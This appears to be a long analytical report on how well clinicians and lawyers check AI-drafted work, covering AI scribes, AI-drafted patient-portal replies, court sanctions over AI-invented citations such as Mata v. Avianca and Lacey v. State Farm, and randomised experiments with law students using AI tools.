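Automated checks don't yet solve the problem. In tests reported by Fox and colleagues, AI models were fairly good at spotting notes with added or altered content but did little better than chance when something was missing. A method designed to detect omissions caught 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of notes without them.

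### Making time for the check

Reminders to check the AI's work are not a solution for doctors, just as they aren't for programmers. Preston and colleagues want hospitals to decide when doctors review the draft, how much time they get and what they can compare it with. They also suggest that doctors could write the most important clinical judgements themselves instead of correcting a complete draft.

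Doctors with little time can first check the parts of a note where errors are most likely to matter. The audit by Fox and colleagues suggests checking allergies and medicines, examinations that may not have happened, the patient's identity, the diagnosis the doctor gave the patient, and plans the note records as already carried out. For example, one scribe recorded a heart tracing as done when the patient still had to book it.

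*From authoring to editing*, a proposal for training doctors to use scribes, notes that published studies don't measure whether clinicians catch the errors in AI drafts. Some errors evidently get through, since Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that the patients' watchdog Healthwatch England found such mistakes. It is impossible to say how common they are without a count of signed notes.

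## AI-drafted replies to patients' messages

In a 2025 experiment, at least 13 of 20 physicians missed each of four errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. The experiment had no group that replied without AI, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better on their own. Errors in drafted replies should be easier to catch than errors in a scribe's note, because the clinician can compare the reply with the patient's message, which is usually short and on the same screen. Doctors mostly check a scribe's note from memory.

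### From message to reply

Patients write to their clinicians through an online portal to ask about symptoms, test results or prescriptions. The AI's draft reply appears below the patient's message, and the clinician either edits and sends it or writes a reply from scratch (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*). According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, more than 100 health systems use AI to draft replies, some through the widely used record software from the company Epic.

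Clinicians have good reason to want help with patients' messages. Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* that these messages increased by 153% between 2020 and 2025. NEPM's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) describes a family physician who can get roughly 500 a week and answers some of them after work. At that volume, one extra minute of checking per message would take more than eight hours a week.

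### Longer replies that resemble the drafts

In an early test at a Boston hospital in 2023, six radiation oncologists answered invented messages from cancer patients as they normally would (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024, *The effect of using a large language model*). They then edited drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4 until they considered them fit to send.

The replies the oncologists wrote themselves averaged 34 words, the AI drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The AI drafts gave patients more education, self-care advice and guidance on what to do if things changed, but were less likely to tell them to come in or to say what the clinician would do next. The edited drafts were much closer in content to the AI drafts than to the oncologists' own replies.

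The oncologists found 58% of the drafts acceptable without editing, according to Mass General Brigham. In 7.1% of their ratings they saw a risk of severe harm if the draft was sent unedited, and in 0.6% they saw a risk of death, mostly because the draft misjudged how urgent the problem was. As in most studies of scribes, the ratings are of unedited drafts.

The replies became more thorough in content, but the oncologists may have put less thought into them. With AI drafts, the oncologists agreed more with each other on clinical content (0.52 instead of 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Chen, Guevara and colleagues suspect the oncologists adopted the AI's assessment of the patient as well as its wording. This could still be useful, since a draft can remind a busy doctor of advice they would have left out.

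### Four errors in eighteen drafts

Joshua Biro and colleagues tested checking more directly in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the set-up. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors:

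- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug

Epocrates reports that, for each of the four errors, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to make an adequate correction. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the errors. Only one physician corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply with an error.

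Diabetic ketoacidosis is a build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin, and it requires emergency treatment. It often causes vomiting and stomach pain, so it can look like a stomach virus. The draft gave general advice about stomach viruses, which can be accurate but still wrong for this child. To catch the error, a physician had to work out from the message what might be wrong with the child, as if there were no draft, and then replace the reply with an instruction to get urgent care. Five of the 20 physicians flagged the problem.

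At least 13 physicians also missed the misspelt drug name, which could be spotted without making a diagnosis. Medical difficulty therefore can't fully explain the missed errors, and some physicians probably read the drafts too quickly.

Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least four others must have edited the draft but left the error in. As with unedited visit notes, the amount of editing is a poor measure of how thoroughly physicians checked the draft.

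### The missing comparison group

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. This fits the model in which a worker checks less as errors become rarer, but the experiment can't confirm it because every physician had a draft for every message. Without a draft, some might still have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug.

Suppose 20 other physicians had answered the same message without a draft and 10 had missed the ketoacidosis. The draft would then seem to have raised the number of misses from 10 to 15, but a difference of that size between two groups of 20 could easily be due to chance. If 15 had missed it without a draft, there would be no sign that the draft did harm. The claim that AI reduced checking therefore goes beyond the evidence. The experiment does show that a physician's review is a weak safeguard against errors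 like these, whatever the physician would have written alone.

An experiment on a different task did compare clinicians' decisions with and without AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made significantly worse treatment decisions with inaccurate AI predictions than without AI. They more often treated patients who didn't need it and more often failed to treat patients who did. To find the overall effect of drafts, researchers would also have to count the errors that good drafts prevent, such as when a draft mentions a possible blood clot that a tired doctor would have overlooked.

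### Feeling safe

After the simulation, 95% of the physicians said the drafts were helpful, 90% trusted them, 80% said they reduced mental effort and 75% considered them safe to use. Since only one physician had corrected all four errors, at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had missed at least one error.

The physicians had little chance to notice this. On average, they corrected 1.3 of the four errors, so they would have seen something wrong in about one draft in 14, when more than one in five was faulty. Clinical experience doesn't always correct the impression that errors are rare, because a patient who gets worse after a reassuring reply may go to an emergency department without telling the physician who sent it.

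Better writing could make clinicians overestimate the safety of AI drafts even more. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians compared Epic's drafts for 51 messages with drafts from two systems run by a hospital. They preferred the hospital's drafts and thought those would need less editing. The drafts differed most in completeness and empathy and less in correctness. A complete and kind reply gives a clinician less reason to suspect an error, even if it is only slightly more likely to be right.

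### Drafts that clinicians choose to use

In everyday work, clinicians ignore most drafts. In three early American studies that Hu and colleagues review, clinicians used between 12% and 20% of drafts, although the share later rose to 36% in one study. In that study, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots had to edit nearly all drafts before sending them. The simulation may therefore exaggerate how often drafts go out unedited.

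Clinicians screen out some errors when they choose which drafts to use. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues at Stanford had an AI model look for errors in 1,570 drafts, 132 of which clinicians had used. On average, it found 0.27 errors per draft in those they used and 0.69 in those they discarded. The discarded drafts more often gave incomplete answers, greeted the patient by the wrong name or included another patient's data.

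Subtle omissions, such as failing to tell the patient to seek more urgent care, made up a slightly larger share of the errors in the drafts that clinicians used. The researchers had expected this because omissions are harder to spot, as they are in scribes' notes. However, the drafts that clinicians used contained only 36 errors, so each of these differences may amount to one or two errors. The AI model also detected errors unreliably. In a sample of 100 drafts, it found errors in 36, while a physician found them in 57. The clinicians may also have corrected some of the errors before sending the replies.

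### Expected edits at Dartmouth

Researchers in a 2026 Dartmouth College study did not time clinicians or observe them editing AI drafts, and press reports about the study disagree on whether drafts save time. JUCM's *Clinicians Rewrite Vast Majority of AI-Drafted Portal Messages* reports that clinicians may spend more time editing a draft than writing a reply, but also that the best models cut the expected editing by 25–26%. Medical Economics describes the latter result as a 26% reduction in "editing time".

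In the paper, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimate editing by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written without them. They collected 146,000 conversations from a rural hospital system and used 144,000 of them to train models. For the tests, they used three sets of 100 to 300 messages each. An AI judge went through the clinician's reply sentence by sentence and looked for matching content in the draft. Anything missing from the draft counted as an expected addition, and anything left over as an expected deletion. The score combines two shares:

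score = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and R is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, did best among the commercial models, with a P of 0.20, an R of 0.43 and an average score of 0.26. The researchers interpret this score as a 26% reduction in edits.

The Dartmouth score was only 0.24 when one clinician's reply was used as the draft for another. Clinicians evidently answer the same message very differently, so an acceptable draft can get a low score. The score also assumes that clinicians would change a draft until it matched what they would have written themselves, but the Boston oncologists' edited replies stayed close to the drafts. Clinicians who behave like them will edit less than the score predicts, and the AI will determine more of what patients read.

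The claim about lost time comes from Dartmouth's own announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which leaves measuring actual editing time to future work. Patient Care Online (2026) also noted that the announcement contained no such measurements. The announcement describes a portal that already uses AI drafts, but according to the paper, the hospital network did not allow the researchers to use their models on live messages. Based on impressions from practice, Tim Burdick, a family physician and one of the researchers, says that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, and that a draft which needs 75% of its text changed may take longer than writing from scratch.

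In the study, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while small models without special training or instructions did so in 2% of their drafts. Those models gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A clinician who only checks whether a draft's advice is correct could easily miss that the draft doesn't ask this question.

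### Less writing, more reading

Studies that measured clinicians' time found small savings or none. Hu and colleagues found that physicians at the University of California, San Diego who had access to drafts spent longer reading messages, took just as long to reply and sent longer replies. UC San Diego's *Study Reveals AI Enhances Physician-Patient Communication* reports that the physicians still found the work less mentally taxing. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that clinicians at a Dutch hospital who used a draft spent less time writing, but the extra time they spent reading cancelled out the saving.

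The reply lengths in the Boston study help explain this. Typing 34 words at 40 words a minute takes 51 seconds, and reading a 169-word draft at 200 words a minute takes just as long. The extra reading time may include careful checking, or there may just be more to read.

NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message. But according to TechTarget, the researchers also estimated that reviewing a draft could more than double the time a clinician spends on a message. Clinicians may also spend much of their editing time on harmless details. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) describes a study in which corrections to clinical interpretation took the most time per message, but scheduling corrections were so frequent that they took the most time overall.

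The largest of these studies covers 983,154 replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University's medical centre. Yesil (2026), in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time*, reports that patients waited 8.6% longer for a reply after the centre introduced AI drafts. When clinicians used a draft, the wait was 29.5% shorter, perhaps partly because they used drafts for messages that were easy to answer. Overton's (2026) headline, *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, applies only to replies for which clinicians used a draft.

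Clinicians at Columbia did no less work after hours overall. When they used drafts, they answered fewer daytime questions about test results in the evening, but if a message arrived outside clinic hours, they were 4.5 percentage points more likely to answer it before the next working day. Yesil suggests that having a draft makes it easier to reply from home. The study did not measure whether those replies were accurate.

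## Court filings with invented citations

In the best-documented American cases of invented citations, an AI tool made up court decisions or quotations, and several lawyers handled the filing without looking them up. Each lawyer either assumed they were real or trusted a colleague to have checked. Unlike a doctor's reply to a patient, a court filing goes to an opponent who gains from finding its errors, so some of the errors come to light, along with sworn accounts of how they happened.

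### From research to signature

Lawyers support their legal arguments by citing authorities, mainly statutes and earlier court decisions. The lawyer or an assistant normally finds these in a database such as Westlaw, reads the relevant passages and builds the argument on them. Before filing, somebody does a cite-check, confirming that each decision exists, that its page numbers and quotations are right, and that it supports the point. A lawyer then signs the document and files it.

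Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a person who signs a court filing certifies that existing law supports its arguments, as far as they know after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The Supreme Court has called this a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". Signers may leave the research to others, but they are still responsible for an invented case that a colleague supplied.

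### Mata v. Avianca

The problem became widely known through Judge Castel's June 2023 ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed what Schwartz wrote. Schwartz researched with ChatGPT, which made up at least six decisions. LoDuca read the filing for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

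Schwartz testified that he "just never thought it could be made up". When he could not find the full text of one decision, he assumed it was unpublished or hard to access. The airline's lawyers then told the court they could not find most of the cases, and LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. When Judge Castel ordered copies of the decisions, the two lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also invented. Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 and found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because of what they did after others had questioned the cases.

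### Two firms and no cite-check

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, the plaintiff's lawyers came from two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates. Their sworn statements and the sanctions order, on file at the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), trace a ten-page brief from hand to hand:

1. A partner at Ellis George was preparing for another trial, so he sent K&L Gates an outline instead of a fuller draft. He had researched it partly with two legal AI tools and Google's Gemini, but did not mention this.
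2. An associate at K&L Gates turned the outline into a brief. He verified the cases he had found himself, but not those in the outline, which he believed were "already cite checked". He had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards.
3. A partner at K&L Gates made general comments on the draft. He "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that somebody would check the citations before filing.
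4. Ellis George prepared the final version and filed it, amid technical trouble, on the day it was due. Its partner assumed that somebody had completed the cite-check.

About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the decisions did not exist. Michael Wilner, a retired judge the court had appointed to handle the dispute, emailed the lawyers that afternoon about two citations he could not verify. About two hours later they sent a new version that replaced those two but still contained about half a dozen AI errors. The K&L Gates partner later wrote that the cite-check had obviously had problems, but that he had been confident they were limited to the two citations Wilner had spotted.

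The associate was thorough with his own research but took a shortcut with the material he received. Hollnagel would insist on thoroughness at this kind of handover. As a precaution, K&L Gates blocked legal AI tools for lawyers without special training. Neither of its lawyers had used AI on the brief, but the policy did not cover AI text from another firm.

The Ellis George partner presumably spent the time that AI saved on trial preparation. Wilner wrote that the brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him, and that the invented cases had almost ended up in a judicial order. He threw out the brief, refused the plaintiff's request and ordered the firms to pay $31,100, of which $26,100 covered the cost of his own work on the problem.

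### Three lawyers at one firm

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama sanctioned three lawyers from Butler Snow, a large firm that was defending Alabama's former prisons commissioner. Two of their motions contained a total of five false citations.

A partner had added the citations while revising a colleague's drafts. He had asked ChatGPT for cases to support points he wanted to make and looked up none of them. The colleague, who signed and filed the motions, read the additions only for grammar and typing errors because he did not usually check citations from his supervisors. The head of the practice group did not read the first motion. He scanned the second on a Sunday night and approved it within about 15 minutes, because the partner had already reviewed it.

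Senior lawyers normally catch junior lawyers' mistakes, but here the senior lawyer introduced the mistake, and the team did not routinely check senior lawyers' work. The head of the group said that whoever added a citation was responsible for its accuracy, and that he and the partner mostly took citations from earlier briefs.

That shortcut had apparently worked for years. After the incident, Butler Snow paid another firm to review the team's filings since April 2023 in Alabama's federal courts and the regional appeals court. Twenty-eight lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other invented decisions. The five already known amount to about one for every 480 citations. Reusing citations from old briefs without rechecking them is fairly safe if somebody checked them the first time. It became dangerous when a citation came from ChatGPT and the colleague who signed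 the filing could not tell the difference.

In June 2023, Butler Snow had warned all its lawyers about invented AI output. It required written permission to use AI tools for research and full checks of anything they produced. The partner admitted he knew the policy and had not followed it.

### Why 2,184 cases give no error rate

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* collects court decisions from around the world that deal with material invented by AI. By 10 October 2026 he had identified 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. The table also includes earlier counts from his database, as reported in EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* (2025) and 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*.

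| Date | Cases identified | Added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 234 | |
| End of September 2025 | about 410 | about 3 |
| Late January 2026 | 979 | about 5 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | about 4 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | about 5 |

Most of these cases involve people representing themselves. Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, found 114 American cases involving lawyers in October 2025 and 160 involving people who represented themselves. Of Charlotin's 50 newest entries in late January 2026, 30 involved people representing themselves, 18 involved lawyers, one involved a prosecutor and one involved a judge. If lawyers still account for about 40%, they are responsible for roughly 600 of the 1,492 American cases.

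The count does not measure how often AI-assisted filings contain invented citations, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. It also leaves out invented citations that courts missed or did not think worth mentioning. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court did not establish whether a brief contained invented material, but Charlotin's checking software found at least two examples.

Judges and opposing lawyers have also become better at spotting invented cases, which raises the count even if filings do not get worse. Suppose people file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, 1% contain an invented citation, and courts notice a fifth of those. The database gains 200 cases. If people file 500,000 such documents the next year, 0.5% contain an invented citation, and courts notice two-fifths of those, the database gains 1,000 cases, five times as many, even though the error rate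 has halved.

The steady pace of additions since autumn 2025 is equally hard to interpret. It could mean that people check more as they use AI more, or that Charlotin can process only so many cases a day. Estimating an error rate would require checking every citation in a random sample of filings, much like the review of the Butler Snow team's work.

### What the lawyers blamed

404 Media reviewed court records in September 2025 to see how lawyers had explained invented citations, and found that they most often blamed their assistants. In the first 12 accounts, seven lawyers said they had filed a draft by someone else, such as a paralegal, a law clerk or a freelance lawyer, and three cited haste or a deadline. A lawyer in Indiana gave both reasons, saying that he had three days to file a brief, asked a paralegal to write it and had no time to review it carefully. Others mentioned vertigo,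 malware or the death of a spouse. The lawyers were trying to avoid punishment, so they may have exaggerated other people's part in the error.

Pfefferkorn found that the 114 cases involved 129 firms and government offices, of which 90% were small or solo practices: 65 were lawyers practising alone and 51 were firms of two to 25 lawyers. She points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff, which would fit an explanation based on time pressure. But she also describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would account for many of the cases even if their lawyers were as careful as anyone else. Researchers would need to know these practices' share of all court filings to show that they are at greater risk.

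Some lawyers were short of time. In Michigan, lawyers had to file about 1,500 pages of exhibits by midnight when their internet connection failed, and they said this disrupted their usual verification. In *Mata*, however, Schwartz and LoDuca had asked for and received an extra month to respond. In *Lacey*, the lawyers got a second chance after a specific warning and still did not check the whole brief. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, describes a New York case, *Ader v. Ader*, in which a lawyer facing a sanctions motion over invented citations responded with a brief that contained even more of them.

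Looking up a decision is also quick. At two minutes each, checking the 27 citations in *Lacey* would have taken 54 minutes, and the five in *Johnson* ten. Lack of time is a poor explanation for not checking that the decisions exist, though it can explain why a lawyer does not read every decision in full.

A better explanation is that the lawyers saw no need to check the citations. Schwartz believed that ChatGPT could not invent a case, and the lawyer who signed the *Johnson* motions believed that his supervisor had used real cases. In the model of Huang and colleagues, a worker who thinks the error rate is close to zero doesn't check, however much time is available. Time pressure may still have contributed indirectly, since teams divide up the checking to save time.

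Ignorance of AI's faults has become a less plausible excuse. In Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), the law librarian Carla Wale is surprised that lawyers still make this mistake after so much news coverage. Even in 2025, the Ellis George partner had read the California bar's guidance on AI before he sent his outline, and the Butler Snow partner knew his firm's policy, but these general warnings led neither of them to look up a case.

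### Fines, fees and disqualification

Courts have raised the penalties. Most of the fines Manasco reviewed in 2025 were between $500 and $5,000, which she considered too small to deter anyone. She publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities. They also had to send her order to the client, the opposing lawyers and the judge in every other case they were working on.

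A judge in Mississippi disqualified lawyers on both sides of a dispute in June 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer whose false citations had already led the judge to end the case. In October 2026, the judge ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

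It is unclear whether penalties work. Manasco argued that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, "there would not be so many cases to cite". But lawyers were also using AI more, and there might have been even more cases without the fines. Five lawyers appear more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample, one of them four times within 30 days, although some may have filed the later documents before any court punished them.

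Heavy penalties can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* calls for sanctions calibrated to protect litigants and avoid overreach. In *Lacey*, Wilner acknowledged that the client lost her request for documents because of her lawyers' mistake.

A larger fine gives lawyers a reason to check citations they suspect might be false, but does little when they are sure a citation is real. Manasco's order may persuade some of these lawyers to check too, because two of the three she punished had not known about the AI. Lawyers who have read the order know that trusting a colleague will not protect them.

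Fee awards differ because they reward the people who find the errors. Opposing lawyers discovered the invented cases in *Mata* and *Johnson*, so they already act as a cross-check. That check is weaker when the opponent has no lawyer, or when lawyers on both sides file AI errors, as in Mississippi.

### Certificates and copies

Hundreds of American judges have issued orders or guidance on AI since 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* gives the example of José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania. People who file documents with him must identify the AI-generated parts, name the tools and certify that they have checked all citations.

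Lawyers who sign a filing already vouch that they made a reasonable inquiry, so a certificate adds little. They can sign both without opening any of the cases, and Pfefferkorn expects some to do so. The certificate may still help as a reminder just before filing, when lawyers can still act on it. Comparing random samples of filings from before and after a judge orders certificates would show whether it does.

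A check is harder to skip when it leaves evidence that it was done. A judge in Montana ordered a man who represented himself to file a paper copy of every authority he cited. A lawyer in Texas, one of those in the 404 Media article, now has his staff print each case and highlight the passage they rely on. The staff have to find the case to do this, and the highlighting helps him check their work faster. The copies need to come from a reliable database, though, since the lawyers in *Mata* submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

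Butler Snow's plan is closer to what Hollnagel recommends for handovers. The firm told Manasco that it would check before filing that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. It also acknowledged that it needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify whatever they sign, even if it comes from a senior colleague.

### Real cases that do not support the argument

Charlotin's software, PelAIkan, can do part of this work by automatically checking references and flagging ones that look invented. AI research tools are less reliable checkers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which leading legal research tools gave hallucinated answers 17% to 33% of the time, though newer versions may do better. One lawyer in Louisiana told a court that she had mistakenly verified her citations with an AI-assisted version of Westlaw instead of the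 ordinary database.

The errors in *Lacey* show how far simple checks can go. The Ellis George partner later listed ten citations that needed correcting, which fall into three groups:

| Check | Problems it would have found |
|---|---|
| Look up the decision | 2 decisions that apparently do not exist |
| Compare the quotation with the original | 6 passages that were misquoted or should not have been in quotation marks |
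| Check the page number | 2 wrong page numbers |

Software with access to the decisions could make all three checks in seconds. Checking whether a real decision supports the argument is much harder, because somebody has to read the decision and compare its facts with those of the new case. At 15 minutes per decision, this would take nearly seven hours for the 27 citations in *Lacey*. Lack of time is a far more convincing reason for skipping this check than for failing to look up a case.

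*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what can happen when a lawyer makes only the easy corrections. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute, the defendants complained that a brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The opposing lawyer admitted that he or she had revised it with AI and had not verified the citations, then filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Software that compared quotations with the originals would not have detected these remaining errors.

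Butler Snow asked Manasco for leniency partly because real decisions supported the points for which its lawyers had cited invented ones. She called this "pure luck" and refused, reasoning that leniency would tempt other lawyers who were already confident in their conclusions to use AI without checking. Such lawyers have little reason to read the cases an AI tool finds for them. If the tools invent fewer cases as they improve, a larger share of the remaining errors will be real cases that do not support the argument, and checking only that the cited cases exist will not reveal them.

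## Experiments on lawyers working with AI

Sanctions cases involve only AI use that went wrong, so they are weak evidence about ordinary legal work. In randomised experiments, law students have usually worked faster with AI without doing worse work, and in one 2026 trial they were also more accurate. The participants were students, though, and nobody gave them more work to fill the time they saved.

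### Two minutes saved per complaint

In early 2022, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues asked 206 students from nine American law schools to read three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit (*Building a Better Lawyer*, 2024). They randomly gave the students a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, AI highlighting in the text, both or neither. The more a word had influenced the AI's summary, the darker its highlighting. The students answered multiple-choice questions about the facts and legal claims, then judged whether the plaintiff should win and explained why.

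Students with only the highlighting took 941 seconds on average for all three complaints, 30% less than the 1,338 seconds taken by students without AI. The summary alone saved no time, and students who had both were slower than those with only the highlighting. Average accuracy was between 85.4% and 87.7% in all four groups.

The students with highlighting were apparently no less thorough. They were as likely as the others to scroll to the end of a complaint, and their explanations were about as long. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that all the students searched until they found the relevant passage and that highlighting shortened the search. But students did no better on questions whose answers were highlighted, so it is unclear how the highlighting helped.

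Every student received $20 regardless of speed or accuracy, so they had little reason to spend the time they saved on checking their work. Two attorneys had reviewed AI summaries of 100 complaints, and 58 were rated fit to publish by both. The researchers used only complaints from those 58, so the experiment can't show whether students would have noticed a misleading summary.

### A reasoning model and a legal research tool

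In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz found that GPT-4 made students much faster at legal drafting but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues tested two newer tools with 127 students: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them.

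The six tasks included a client email, a legal memo and a contract. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), each student did two tasks with each tool and two without AI. The table combines results from LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) with the count for unaided students from vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025).

| Measure | o1-preview | Vincent AI | No AI |
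|---|---|---|---|
| Time, on five of the six tasks | 12–28% less | 14–37% less | |
| Quality, on four of the six tasks | 10–28% higher | 8–15% higher | |
| Hallucinations, such as invented cases | 11 | 3 | 4 |

The hallucinations were in the work that students handed in, so they count as errors the students missed. Most studies of medical drafts did not count missed errors. If every student finished every task, there were 254 pieces of work per condition, and the 11 hallucinations with o1-preview amount to about one for every 23 pieces. The difference between 11 and 4 could be due to chance. vLex, which makes Vincent AI, advertised that its tool hallucinated less than people did, based on a difference of one hallucination.

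Most of the improvement in quality was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, though o1-preview also improved the legal analysis on three tasks. Evidence that the tools made the work more accurate was mixed, except that o1-preview helped when students analysed a single complaint they had in front of them. Neither tool improved the quality of the contract. A supervisor who judges a memo by how well it reads could therefore overestimate how much more reliable AI has made it.

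### AI at the start and at the end

Another trial tested whether students who use AI understand the law less well afterwards. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* and Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describe the experiment, which four University of Minnesota professors published in April 2026. About 100 students worked through four tasks on an unfamiliar area of property law:

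1. They summarised a legal rule from five sources in up to 75 minutes. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other worked without AI.
2. Both groups answered six questions from memory, without AI.
3. Both groups wrote a memo applying the rule to a client's problem, again without AI.
4. Both groups had 20 minutes to revise that memo with Gemini.

The students who started with AI wrote summaries that were 50% to 70% better, and they finished sooner. They understood the rule at least as well as the other students, though the researchers had expected the opposite, and their later memos were better too. Minnesota Law interprets this as a sign that AI strengthened their independent reasoning. A simpler explanation is that students could consult their own summaries while writing the memo, and the AI group had better ones.

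In the last task, weak memos often improved, while strong ones sometimes got worse. The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or under severe time pressure. This advice is sensible, but the result is weak evidence for it, because some memos score high partly through luck in the marking and tend to score lower the next time even if their quality hasn't changed. The researchers would have needed a group that revised without AI to separate this effect from any harm the AI did.

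### Default judgments in Los Angeles

The best evidence that AI can make legal checking more thorough comes from the review of default judgments, in which a court orders someone sued over a debt to pay because they didn't respond. There is usually no opponent to find errors, since only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases at the Los Angeles Superior Court respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court's attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

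The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted such a judgment. The court should have refused it in 4% of the cases and reduced the amount in 10%, and the creditor should first have corrected the paperwork in 32%.

They then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Some worked without AI. The others saw an AI recommendation on each requirement, with quotations they could look up in the original filing.

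Students with AI got 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements right and took 25.9% less time. Across all seven requirements, the average time works out at about 4.3 minutes per case with AI and 5.8 without. The next table converts the paper's percentages into the number of defects students found for five of the seven requirements. The other two had no defects.

| Requirement | Defects | Found without AI | Found with AI |
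|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment proven and within the time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Debtor's address proven | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance owed proven | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Ownership of the debt proven | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 |

Recall, the share of defects that students found, was therefore 84% with AI and 75% without. Missed defects fell from 22 to 14, but six of the eight additional defects caught with AI involved a single requirement, and the total difference could be due to chance. False alarms fell much more, from roughly 144 to 76. About nine-tenths of the gain in accuracy came from students wrongly rejecting paperwork less often. Fewer false alarms spare creditors and the court unnecessary work, but do little for a debtor who faces an unjustified judgment.

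The students caught most of the AI's mistakes, although they accepted a few that unaided students avoided. Accuracy improved most on requirements that involved searching many pages for one fact, such as the balance owed, where students made 62% fewer errors. The AI found the passage, and the student only had to confirm that it supported the AI's claim. Highlighted routes gave people the same advantage in the maze experiments.

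Students with AI used less than half of their ten minutes and still missed 14 defects. They evidently didn't spend all the time the AI saved on further checking, even though they had no other cases to work on.

### Searching a whole collection

In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents. A large company may have millions of emails, far more than its lawyers can read. With technology-assisted review, lawyers label some of the documents, and software learns from these labels to rank the rest by how likely they are to be relevant. *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* (Chang, 2026) cites research by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, who found that this method can be more effective and more efficient than having people read everything.

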